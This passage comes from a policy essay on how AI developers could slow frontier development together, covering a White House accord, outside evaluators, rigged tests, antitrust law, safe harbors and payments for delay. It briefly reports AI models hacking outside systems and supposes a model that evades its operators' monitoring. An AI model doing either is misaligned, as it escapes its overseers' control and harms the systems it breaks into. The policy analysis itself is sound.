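The most prominent agreement so far leaves the decision to slow down with the companies. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

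- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

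The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility of Congress later turning the measures into law. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down. The outside auditor can report that a company's controls are failing, but the board decides what to do about it.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks celebrated the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu also notes that The New York Times revealed the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could likewise ignore the kind of internal team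 the accord requires, although its reports would now also go to the board.

The accord does give developers some cover for letting in outside auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions it alongside Amodei's promise when introducing the METR team. An executive can tell skeptical investors that the president asked for auditors, but not that he asked for a delay.

### Amodei's proposal for a government veto

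In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a broader effort to pace frontier AI development. Under his proposal, the government could block both the release of a model and training inside a company.

A veto over releases alone would resemble drug approval. It would leave a large gap, since a developer could still use a blocked model to build the next one. A veto over internal training would close much of that gap, but officials could use it only if evaluators inside the company told them what it was training.

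A law that lets an official stop AI projects would give a chief executive who wants to slow down the best cover available, because disobeying would be illegal and the same law would restrain her competitors. She would also give up more control than under any voluntary arrangement, since the official could stop a project she believed was safe.

Much would depend on what happens when the agency doesn't answer in time. An understaffed agency could halt the industry by falling behind if models stay blocked until officials approve them, but it will stop very little if companies may proceed unless officials object. The 30-day rule for drug trials lets companies proceed unless officials object. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, seems closer to that rule than to a ban with exceptions.

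OpenAI has also argued for a larger federal role. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, the company points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no private company can match. These resources are good reasons to involve officials in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They are less useful for judging whether a company is automating its research too fast, which AI companies understand better than anyone in government.

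### Capture

An outside body may come to see things as the company does. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also thinks METR is far too small for the job.

Financial interests can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But in September it chose Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and so benefits when new models arrive quickly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. In the same document, Anthropic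 acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see, or how they should report.

Congress could end evaluators' financial dependence on developers by charging every frontier developer a fee and having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. It could also require evaluators to move to a different developer every few years. Neither measure would guarantee independence, because some bank examiners became deferential even though they never depended on the goodwill of individual banks. The finance professor David Beim found this when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked him to review its supervisors' work after the 2008 financial crisis. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is a hopeful sign, but METR has had employee-like access for less than two months.

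### Rigged tests

A developer that knows what a test contains can train its model to pass without making it safer. Alaga and Schuett would keep some test questions secret and run long evaluations with human participants, which are hard to prepare for. They also point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested was not the one OpenAI released. An auditor could prevent such a switch by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and having the company that runs the computers later check the released model against it.

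Some developers might want a model to fail its test. A leader could trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, and a company that had fallen behind could do it to catch up. To counter this, Alaga and Schuett propose open testing and protection for whistleblowers. Open testing conflicts with keeping the questions secret. An auditor could publish them after the result, but would then have to write new ones for every test.

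The larger difficulty is that many of the necessary tests don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a proposed federal framework because nobody has agreed on how to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Those companies should help develop the tests because they have the expertise, but they should not choose the passing score.

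### Political misuse

A government that can stop training could use that power against a company it dislikes. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to the president's supporters, and officials might find more faults in Anthropic's models than in a friendlier company's. Days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If a group like this decided which models could go ahead, people would struggle to tell its safety judgments from the president's preferences.

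The opposite failure, in which officials have the power to order a slowdown but never use it, may be more likely under an administration that wants companies to press ahead. A developer that wanted to slow down would then be worse off than with no regulator, because investors would ask why it was slowing down when the government saw no need.

To limit misuse, the law could set the criteria in advance and apply them to every developer, require written reasons, make each order expire after a few months, and allow a quick appeal to a court. But a precisely defined trigger is easier to game, since a developer can train its model to stay just below it. Giving officials more discretion makes gaming harder but favoritism easier.

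A standard waiting period for every significantly more capable model avoids much of this trouble. Officials can't single out one company, and a developer has no danger test to rig, although it may still pretend that a new model is only a minor update. But safe models wait as long as dangerous ones, so legislators would probably keep the standard wait short and let a regulator decide when a longer delay is needed.

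## What legal protection would developers need to slow down together?

Congress has not required AI developers to slow down, so those that want to do so together would have to agree on it among themselves. Such an agreement could be a crime under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

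### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Judges examine most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds of agreement as automatically illegal ("illegal per se") and don't consider any justification for them. The best-known example is price-fixing, and another is an agreement to limit output, which has much the same effect. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake a third less bread, the price of bread will rise even though the bakeries never discussed prices.

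Felstead argues that a joint pause takes the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Customers would keep paying for an older model, and no rival would offer them a better one. If a court saw the pause this way, it would never consider the developers' evidence that the new models were dangerous.

The penalties are severe. The Justice Department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses and collect the full amount from any one of the companies. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Their losses would be $120 million, so the award would be $360 million.

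A company that has just raised $81 billion could afford that. Its executives would probably worry more about prosecution, or about a court order that ended the slowdown just as a rival pulled ahead. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to act.

### Can safety be a defense?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead relies mainly on *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry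 can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its market is too dangerous.

Developers that agreed to slow down would make almost the same argument. They could reply that the engineers' clients at least chose whom to hire, while an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from an AI company. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient for this reason, particularly if outsiders monitored the pause and a failed test had triggered it.

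They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games. The court reasoned that a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, but the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) still lost. Developers could similarly argue that a common safety test can't exist without an agreement. This argument would be harder to make for a pause, because each developer can build models without an agreement.

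Many antitrust lawyers nevertheless think that careful safety cooperation is already legal. Miller wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust experts about a joint slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and several thought existing law was adequate, though many wanted federal agencies to publish guidance. One suggested working through a standards body. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition.

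Some of this disagreement disappears if one separates the things that developers might do together.

| What developers do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each delays by its own decision | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| They exchange test results about a danger | Rule of reason, and probably legal if they leave out prices and product plans |
| They write a common safety test through a standards body | Rule of reason, and probably legal if using the test is voluntary |
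| Each hires the same auditor, which can tell all of them to pause | Uncertain, because a court might see one agreement behind the separate contracts |
| They promise each other to delay | Serious risk of automatic illegality |
| They obey a law that orders the delay | Legal, because there is no agreement |

The experts' confidence is easiest to justify when developers share information and write tests. Felstead worries mostly about the promise to delay, and a developer that fears losing its competitive position needs that promise.

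Legal doubt can discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a rival's model.

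The article also considers companies that might want to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, when a recent executive order asks for only 30. Each might fear falling behind if it did so alone, but an agreement to do it together could be illegal. The article's authors helped the bill's sponsors with an exemption and now support it, so they have reason to emphasize the legal obstacle. But they acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries also keep the companies from cooperating.

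A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters often take months, and they don't stop customers or states from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that they did so mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it. The plaintiffs say this reduces the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the US.

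*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for each company's own responsibility. They do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their theory would therefore leave Anthropic free to delay its own training, as it did in November.

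The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that parallel behavior isn't enough, because competitors often do the same thing for their own reasons. The executives who replied to Amodei endorsed an opinion but didn't set a pace of development. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement, but in it they asked the government to act.

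The plaintiffs must then show that they lost something. Anthropic could answer by citing METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed. That might win the case, but it would embarrass Anthropic, which has told its staff and Congress that it wants to slow down.

No ruling had been reported by early December, and courts seldom rule on a large class action within three months. Even if this suit fails, a firmer agreement would give future plaintiffs a stronger case.

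Conditional promises need particular care. Suppose Anthropic publicly offers to wait 60 days if four named rivals promise the same, and all four do. A court could read the five announcements as an offer and four acceptances. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to an enforcement action. In 2006 Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had used a public call with analysts to invite its main competitor to end a price war.

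### The argument over an exemption

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start building confidence in its safety work. They may have had different things in mind, since a company can let evaluators in without permission but would need legal protection to negotiate a common delay safely.

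Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said three days after the essay that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

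Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. By October, the administration was calling this "moat-digging", a moat being business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. Outside the administration, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse", though it also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

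The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could let the leading companies save money while expensive rules kept smaller ones from catching up. But it applies more to a broad exemption than to one that smaller companies could join on equal terms. The request has also made the companies look self-interested to the officials whose help they need, so a developer can lose face by asking for legal protection.

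### What the July bill would allow

On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create an exemption. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and never mentions a slowdown. The supporters it lists range from Google to the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

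The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would permit developers to agree to reduce AI security risks by delaying or limiting the development, training, use or release of AI. It would separately cover the exchange of information about those risks. An earlier version, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on 13 July as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, protected only the exchange of information and assistance for coordinating such delays. The sponsors' text of 23 July also protected the agreements themselves.

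The exemption would work as follows:

1. The companies identify a covered risk. The six categories include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm.
2. Before delaying anything, they give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They do not need approval.
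3. If somebody sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an insubstantial part of what they did.
4. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall.

The exclusive-purpose test suits information sharing better than a slowdown. A developer that agrees to wait only if its rivals wait is protecting both the public and its own competitive position. It could argue that the condition only makes the safety measure commercially feasible, but a plaintiff would argue that it serves a second purpose, and the developer could not be sure of winning in court.

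The attorney general's power also makes the protection depend on politics. One of the listed risks is that China or another hostile country will develop AI that threatens national security. An administration that thinks an American slowdown would help China could ask a court to end the slowdown, arguing that it increases this risk.

The bill would keep the companies' notices secret, set no time limit on a delay, and not require anyone to check that the companies were waiting. It expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets, but only in the clause on information sharing. A delay agreement that fixed prices or divided markets should still fail the exclusive-purpose test, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

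Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. No such exemption had become law by early December. A developer that secretly wants to race can currently blame legal advice for not coordinating, and an exemption would remove that excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies that can legally coordinate on threats "lose the excuse for staying silent".

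### What earlier exemptions protected

The bill has several precedents, but most of them covered something easier to permit than a slowdown.

| Precedent | What companies could do together | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' decree, 1969 | Less than before, because the decree ended an alleged agreement to hold back pollution devices | The carmakers had to license patents and stop sharing some research | Each carmaker had to work more independently |
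| Cooperative research acts, 1984 and 1993 | Research and, later, production | Notice to the government within 90 days, in return for limited damages | Companies registered hundreds of ventures |
| Cybersecurity exemption, 2015 | Share information about cyber threats and help each other respond | A cybersecurity purpose only | Greater legal certainty, but use of a government sharing system later fell |
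| Defense Production Act | Carry out agreements that help national defense | Government sponsorship, the attorney general's approval and official supervision | Suppliers coordinated medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| EU sustainability guidelines, 2023 | Set common standards | Open participation, and either little effect on price and quality or a small market share | Companies still judge for themselves whether they qualify |

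Two cases against carmakers show regulators' fear that companies will use cooperation to avoid competing. In the 1950s the American manufacturers began sharing patents on pollution-control devices without charging royalties. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing and had delayed installing some devices. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

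An AI slowdown would differ from those agreements because it would delay technology that might endanger the public, not technology that protected it. Developers could still use a slowdown as cover for skimping on safeguards. An exemption should therefore let them agree on when to use or release a more capable model, but leave them competing to make their models safe.

The research acts of 1984 and 1993 offer milder protection. They require courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and they limit damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government. In the earlier example, subscribers would collect $120 million instead of $360 million. But with narrow exceptions, Congress excluded agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. Developers could therefore use these laws to protect a joint safety laboratory, but not an agreement to stop their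 own training.

The cybersecurity exemption is the bill's model. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies still worried about private lawsuits. Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. According to Just Security, it may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. Government inspectors later found that participation in the federal system for automated sharing fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022. Companies may see little reason to cooperate even when the law allows it.

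The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to what developers need, because it protects agreements as well as conversations. The government invites companies to draw up a plan, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records. The government usually uses the act to increase production, but "national defense" is a broad term, and a president could try to apply it to a slowdown without waiting for Congress. President Trump, who has rejected the companies' calls for regulation, seems unlikely to try.

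European guidance is more open to arguments about the public good. Companies can set a common standard fairly safely if, among other things, everyone can join, members may do better than the standard, and outsiders don't have to follow it. In addition, either the standard must not significantly affect price or quality, or the members' combined market share must be no more than 20%. A delay would make the leading AI developers' products worse, at least for a while, and their combined share is above 20%.

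Developers would need a legal defense specific to their agreement, as Europe's washing-machine makers did when they agreed to stop selling their least efficient machines. The European Commission accepted that agreement in 1999, estimating that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. AI developers would struggle to make a similar estimate, because nobody can measure the danger of an untrained model the way they can measure a washing machine's electricity use.

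### Why a legal requirement is simpler

A law that orders every developer to wait avoids the antitrust problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company that obeys a law hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term.

In 2013, energy companies and other groups in the Netherlands planned to close five old coal-fired power plants early as part of a national energy agreement. The Dutch competition authority objected because it estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about €75 million a year and bring environmental benefits worth only about €30 million. The government then imposed efficiency requirements that the old plants couldn't meet, so the companies closed them without needing an agreement that would have broken competition law.

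A president's encouragement is not enough to protect developers from antitrust law. In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had not authorized the scheme. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore gives little protection to developers that use its regular meetings to agree on a delay.

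Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government since 1961, even when the companies hope the law will hurt their rivals. The AI companies can jointly ask Congress to require a 60-day wait, but they would be wise not to start one together in the meantime.

Some opponents of self-regulation would welcome a requirement. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord and urged Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert also preferred regulation to an exemption.

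### Could shareholders sue?

Shareholders are a smaller legal obstacle than customers. American courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even if the decision loses money. A board that delayed a model after reading a worrying test report would have a strong defense, as long as it told investors the truth about its reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more legal freedom to slow down because they are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors can therefore give more weight to safety, though the law doesn't specify how much. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so its board would do better to justify a delay by citing the long-term harm an accident would do to the business.

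Directors can also face lawsuits for ignoring danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A board's duties to shareholders are therefore a poor excuse for refusing to slow down. Those duties are also no defense to an antitrust charge, since directors may not knowingly break the law to benefit the company.

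### Should compliance protect a developer from other lawsuits?

Developers may also want protection from lawsuits by people their models harm. A legislature could reward a company that completes a waiting period and passes an outside audit by barring lawsuits over damage its model later causes. This would partly compensate the developer for what it loses by waiting and give investors a commercial reason to approve of the delay.

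Opponents reply that a company with such a shield has little reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a compliant model still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a further precaution costing $30 million would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 million in expected damage, so a company that has to pay for the damage will take it, but one that can't be sued saves $30 million by skipping it. The shield does the most harm when the rules are out of date, which is likely in a field that changes every few months.

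The threat of lawsuits also has limits, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. This is a reason to add regulation to liability, but not to excuse companies from liability for damage they can pay for.

American law is split on whether federal approval protects a company from state lawsuits. Since 2008, makers of medical devices that passed the strictest federal review have been largely protected from state lawsuits over their design. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that approval of a drug's label gives its maker no such general protection. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed in October 2026 to make it easier to sue AI developers. A legislature could compromise by treating compliance as evidence of care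 that a victim can rebut.

A slowdown needs much less than general legal immunity. The law could protect developers from claims by customers and competitors over the delay itself, while leaving them liable for any harm their models cause once in use.

### Terms for a narrow safe harbor

An antitrust safe harbor for a slowdown would need more limits than the July bill contains, and in one respect it should be more generous. Its main terms could be these:

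- **Conduct.** It covers only named delays, such as a wait before developers use a new model for research. Prices, customers, hiring and safeguards stay outside it, and so do payments between competitors.
- **Purpose.** The companies have to show that the delay is a reasonable response to a documented danger and lasts no longer than necessary. They don't have to prove that they had no commercial motive.
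- **Approval.** They notify the Justice Department and may start immediately, but the department has 15 days to object with written reasons. A court can review the objection.
- **Verification.** An outside evaluator checks each company and tells the others only whether it is complying, so that rivals don't learn one another's plans.
- **Openness.** Any developer can join on the same terms, members may be more cautious than the agreement requires, and nobody may punish a company for staying out. The public can read the agreement, apart from dangerous technical details.
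- **Expiry.** Protection ends after 90 days unless the companies produce new evidence, and Congress has to renew the whole scheme after a few years.
- **Lawsuits.** Companies that keep to an agreement are safe from federal, state and private antitrust claims, even if the department later changes its mind. They lose this protection for anything they do outside it.

If tests showed that a new type of model could evade its operators' monitoring, five developers could notify the department and begin a 60-day wait the same day. If the department objected two weeks later and the court agreed, each developer would have to go back to deciding on its own, but nobody could sue them over the two weeks they had waited. They would still need advice on European law, since Congress can't exempt them from it.

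## Should developers be paid or bought out to slow down?

Legal permission to slow down together would not give developers back the revenue they lose by doing it. Somebody could make up the loss, or arrange for it to be smaller, in several ways:

- A government, or a fund that several governments pay into, could compensate a developer with public money.
- Rivals that want to keep going could pay a developer to hold back.
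- One developer could buy another, or the two could merge, which would end the race between them.
- Developers could share profits, so that a company that falls behind still gains from the leader's success.
- A rule could limit a developer's research but leave it free to sell its models.

Some of these arrangements could worsen a developer's loss of face, even though they are meant to protect its position. A chief executive who takes money to stop may look as if she has given up on winning or extorted the public.

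### How large is the bill?

Suppose a slowdown delays a developer's revenue by *d* months without otherwise changing it. Over a period from month 0 to month *T*, the developer loses the revenue it would have earned in the last *d* months, minus its revenue in the *d* months before the period began. The rest cancels out because the developer still earns it within the period, *d* months later. If *R*(*a*, *b*) is the revenue it would have earned between months *a* and *b* without the slowdown, the loss is *R*(*T* − *d*, *T*) − *R*(−*d*, 0).

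Sacra's *Anthropic* summarizes the revenue figures in Anthropic's share prospectus, which can be used to estimate what a three-month delay would cost. Revenue was $2.04 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then $4.73 billion, $11.56 billion and $16.96 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If all of this revenue had come three months later, Anthropic would have received about $18.3 billion from January to September 2026 instead of $33.2 billion. The $14.9 billion loss is the third-quarter revenue, which would have moved past September, minus the $2.04 billion from late 2025, which would have moved into the first quarter.

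That is 45% of nine months' revenue, which is a lot for a three-month delay, because Anthropic was growing very fast. Growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The table applies the formula to the 12 months after September 2026 at different growth rates, with amounts in billions of dollars.

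| Growth per quarter | Revenue over the year with no delay | Loss from a six-week delay | Loss from a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 87 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 109 | 9 | 18 |
| 47% | 195 | 32 | 62 |

If a developer's revenue grows steadily by *g* per quarter, a three-month delay loses it *g*/(1 + *g*) of the revenue it would otherwise have earned in any period, so 20% growth means losing one sixth. The total loss in dollars grows with the period counted, but stops growing once revenue levels off. If Anthropic's revenue leveled off at $200 billion a year, a three-month delay starting in October 2026 would cost it about $33 billion in total. That is a quarter's revenue at the final level ($50 billion) minus the $17 billion from the quarter before the delay.

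The formula assumes that a pause delays the whole business by the length of the pause. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training probably won't do that, because the rest of its work continues, so the six-week column is more of an upper limit than a forecast.

### What the formula leaves out

OpenAI's figures show how the formula can mislead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion over three months with or without a three-month delay, so the formula would put its loss at zero.

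This can't be right. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, notes that the same measure had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and both articles connect the stall with the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. A company with a disappointing model needs the next one badly. If OpenAI postponed it, revenue might fall instead of staying flat. (Annualized revenue is also an informal measure, which extends a recent period to a full year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own.)

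The formula leaves out customers who switch to a competitor during the delay. Many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sacra says they move work between them as new releases change which model is best. If one developer slows down alone, its revenue may therefore be lower as well as delayed. The formula fits a joint slowdown much better, because when every developer slows down by the same amount, the delay gives customers no reason to switch. Compensating each company should therefore cost less in a joint slowdown than in a unilateral one.

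Lost revenue is also different from lost profit, because a delay would cut Anthropic's revenue but not the bills it has already committed to pay. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Some of these contracts require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

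Other costs would fall, because serving fewer customers takes fewer computers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing that it could presumably have cut back. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so if a government replaced all its lost revenue, the company might end up better off than if it had never slowed down. A fairer payment would cover lost profit and the bills the company can't avoid.

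Nobody can calculate what a chance of winning the AI race is worth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If Anthropic's managers believe that, even $62 billion might not persuade them to give up their place in the race.

Cash isn't the main obstacle for Anthropic either. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, which is enough to pay for a three-month delay at any growth rate in the table. OpenAI has less money to spare. Forlini reports that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet but expects to burn $45 billion this year, and that it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. Compensation would matter more to a developer in OpenAI's position, or to a smaller one.

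Buying a leading developer would be far more expensive than paying it to wait. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, which is more than 80 times the loss from a three-month delay at 20% growth. After a buyout, the developer's researchers could also resign and start another company. Anthropic began that way, when a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021.

### What earlier payments achieved

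Governments have paid for restraint many times, with very mixed results.

| Payment | Sum | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | Roughly $17 billion | Russia diluted the uranium and delivered it as reactor fuel | Russia eliminated 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads |
| North Korea, from 1994 | Two reactors priced at about $4.6 billion, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | North Korea froze its plutonium program under inspection | The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed |
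| Montreal Protocol fund, from 1990 | More than $4 billion | Developing countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | They had almost entirely stopped making the main ones by 2010 |
| Credits for destroying HFC-23, from 2005 | About €4.7 billion, by an early estimate | Factories destroyed a waste gas | They destroyed a great deal, but some made extra gas to destroy |
| Ecuador's Yasuní offer, 2007–2013 | $3.6 billion sought, about $13 million received | Ecuador would leave oil under a national park | Ecuador withdrew the offer and drilled |
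| German lignite (brown coal), from 2020 | €4.35 billion | Two companies would close plants on a timetable ending in 2038 | The larger one later agreed to finish by 2030 for no extra money |
| New England fishing boats, 1990s | About $24 million | Owners gave up their boats and permits | 79 boats left, but 62 idle ones began fishing |

The uranium deal worked best. It also let Russia save face, because Russia was selling a valuable product to American power companies and nobody had to describe the money as a reward for disarming. Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, had suggested the deal in a 1991 newspaper article. Russia was paid for what it delivered, and American monitors could visit the plants that diluted the uranium. The two sides quarreled over prices in the 1990s, but Russia needed the money and had far more weapons uranium than it wanted.

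A government could copy this by buying something from a developer that delays training its next model. For example, it might rent the computers the developer would have used and lend them to university researchers. The chief executive could then announce a large contract as well as a delay. But diluted uranium is slow and expensive to turn back into weapons material, while a developer can restart a postponed training run within days. The government would therefore have to pay monthly, each time after someone had checked that the training was still on hold.

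North Korea's deal was harder to keep because each side had to wait years for what it wanted. The target date for the first reactor was 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002, and the oil often arrived late. Inspectors confirmed that the plutonium program at Yongbyon stayed frozen. But in October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its Yongbyon reactor and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

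Eight years without new plutonium was a real benefit, and the payments could stop when the deal broke down. If a government paid an AI developer only to postpone pre-training, the developer could likewise take another route by using the freed computers for reinforcement learning.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, had ratified it, so the first governments to sign didn't have to act alone. Its fund came three years later, mainly to bring in developing countries such as China and India, and paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The protocol's trade rules gave countries another reason to join, because those that stayed out risked losing trade.

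Limiting payments to "extra cost" would be useful for AI too. A fund could pay for outside evaluators, better security and computing for monitoring, and an auditor could check the invoices. Covering these costs would be cheaper than replacing revenue, and developers would find them harder to exaggerate. But chemical companies could make money from the substitutes, whereas a developer that slows down has only its older models to sell. Paying for its evaluators would do little about customers leaving for a better model.

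### Payments that made things worse

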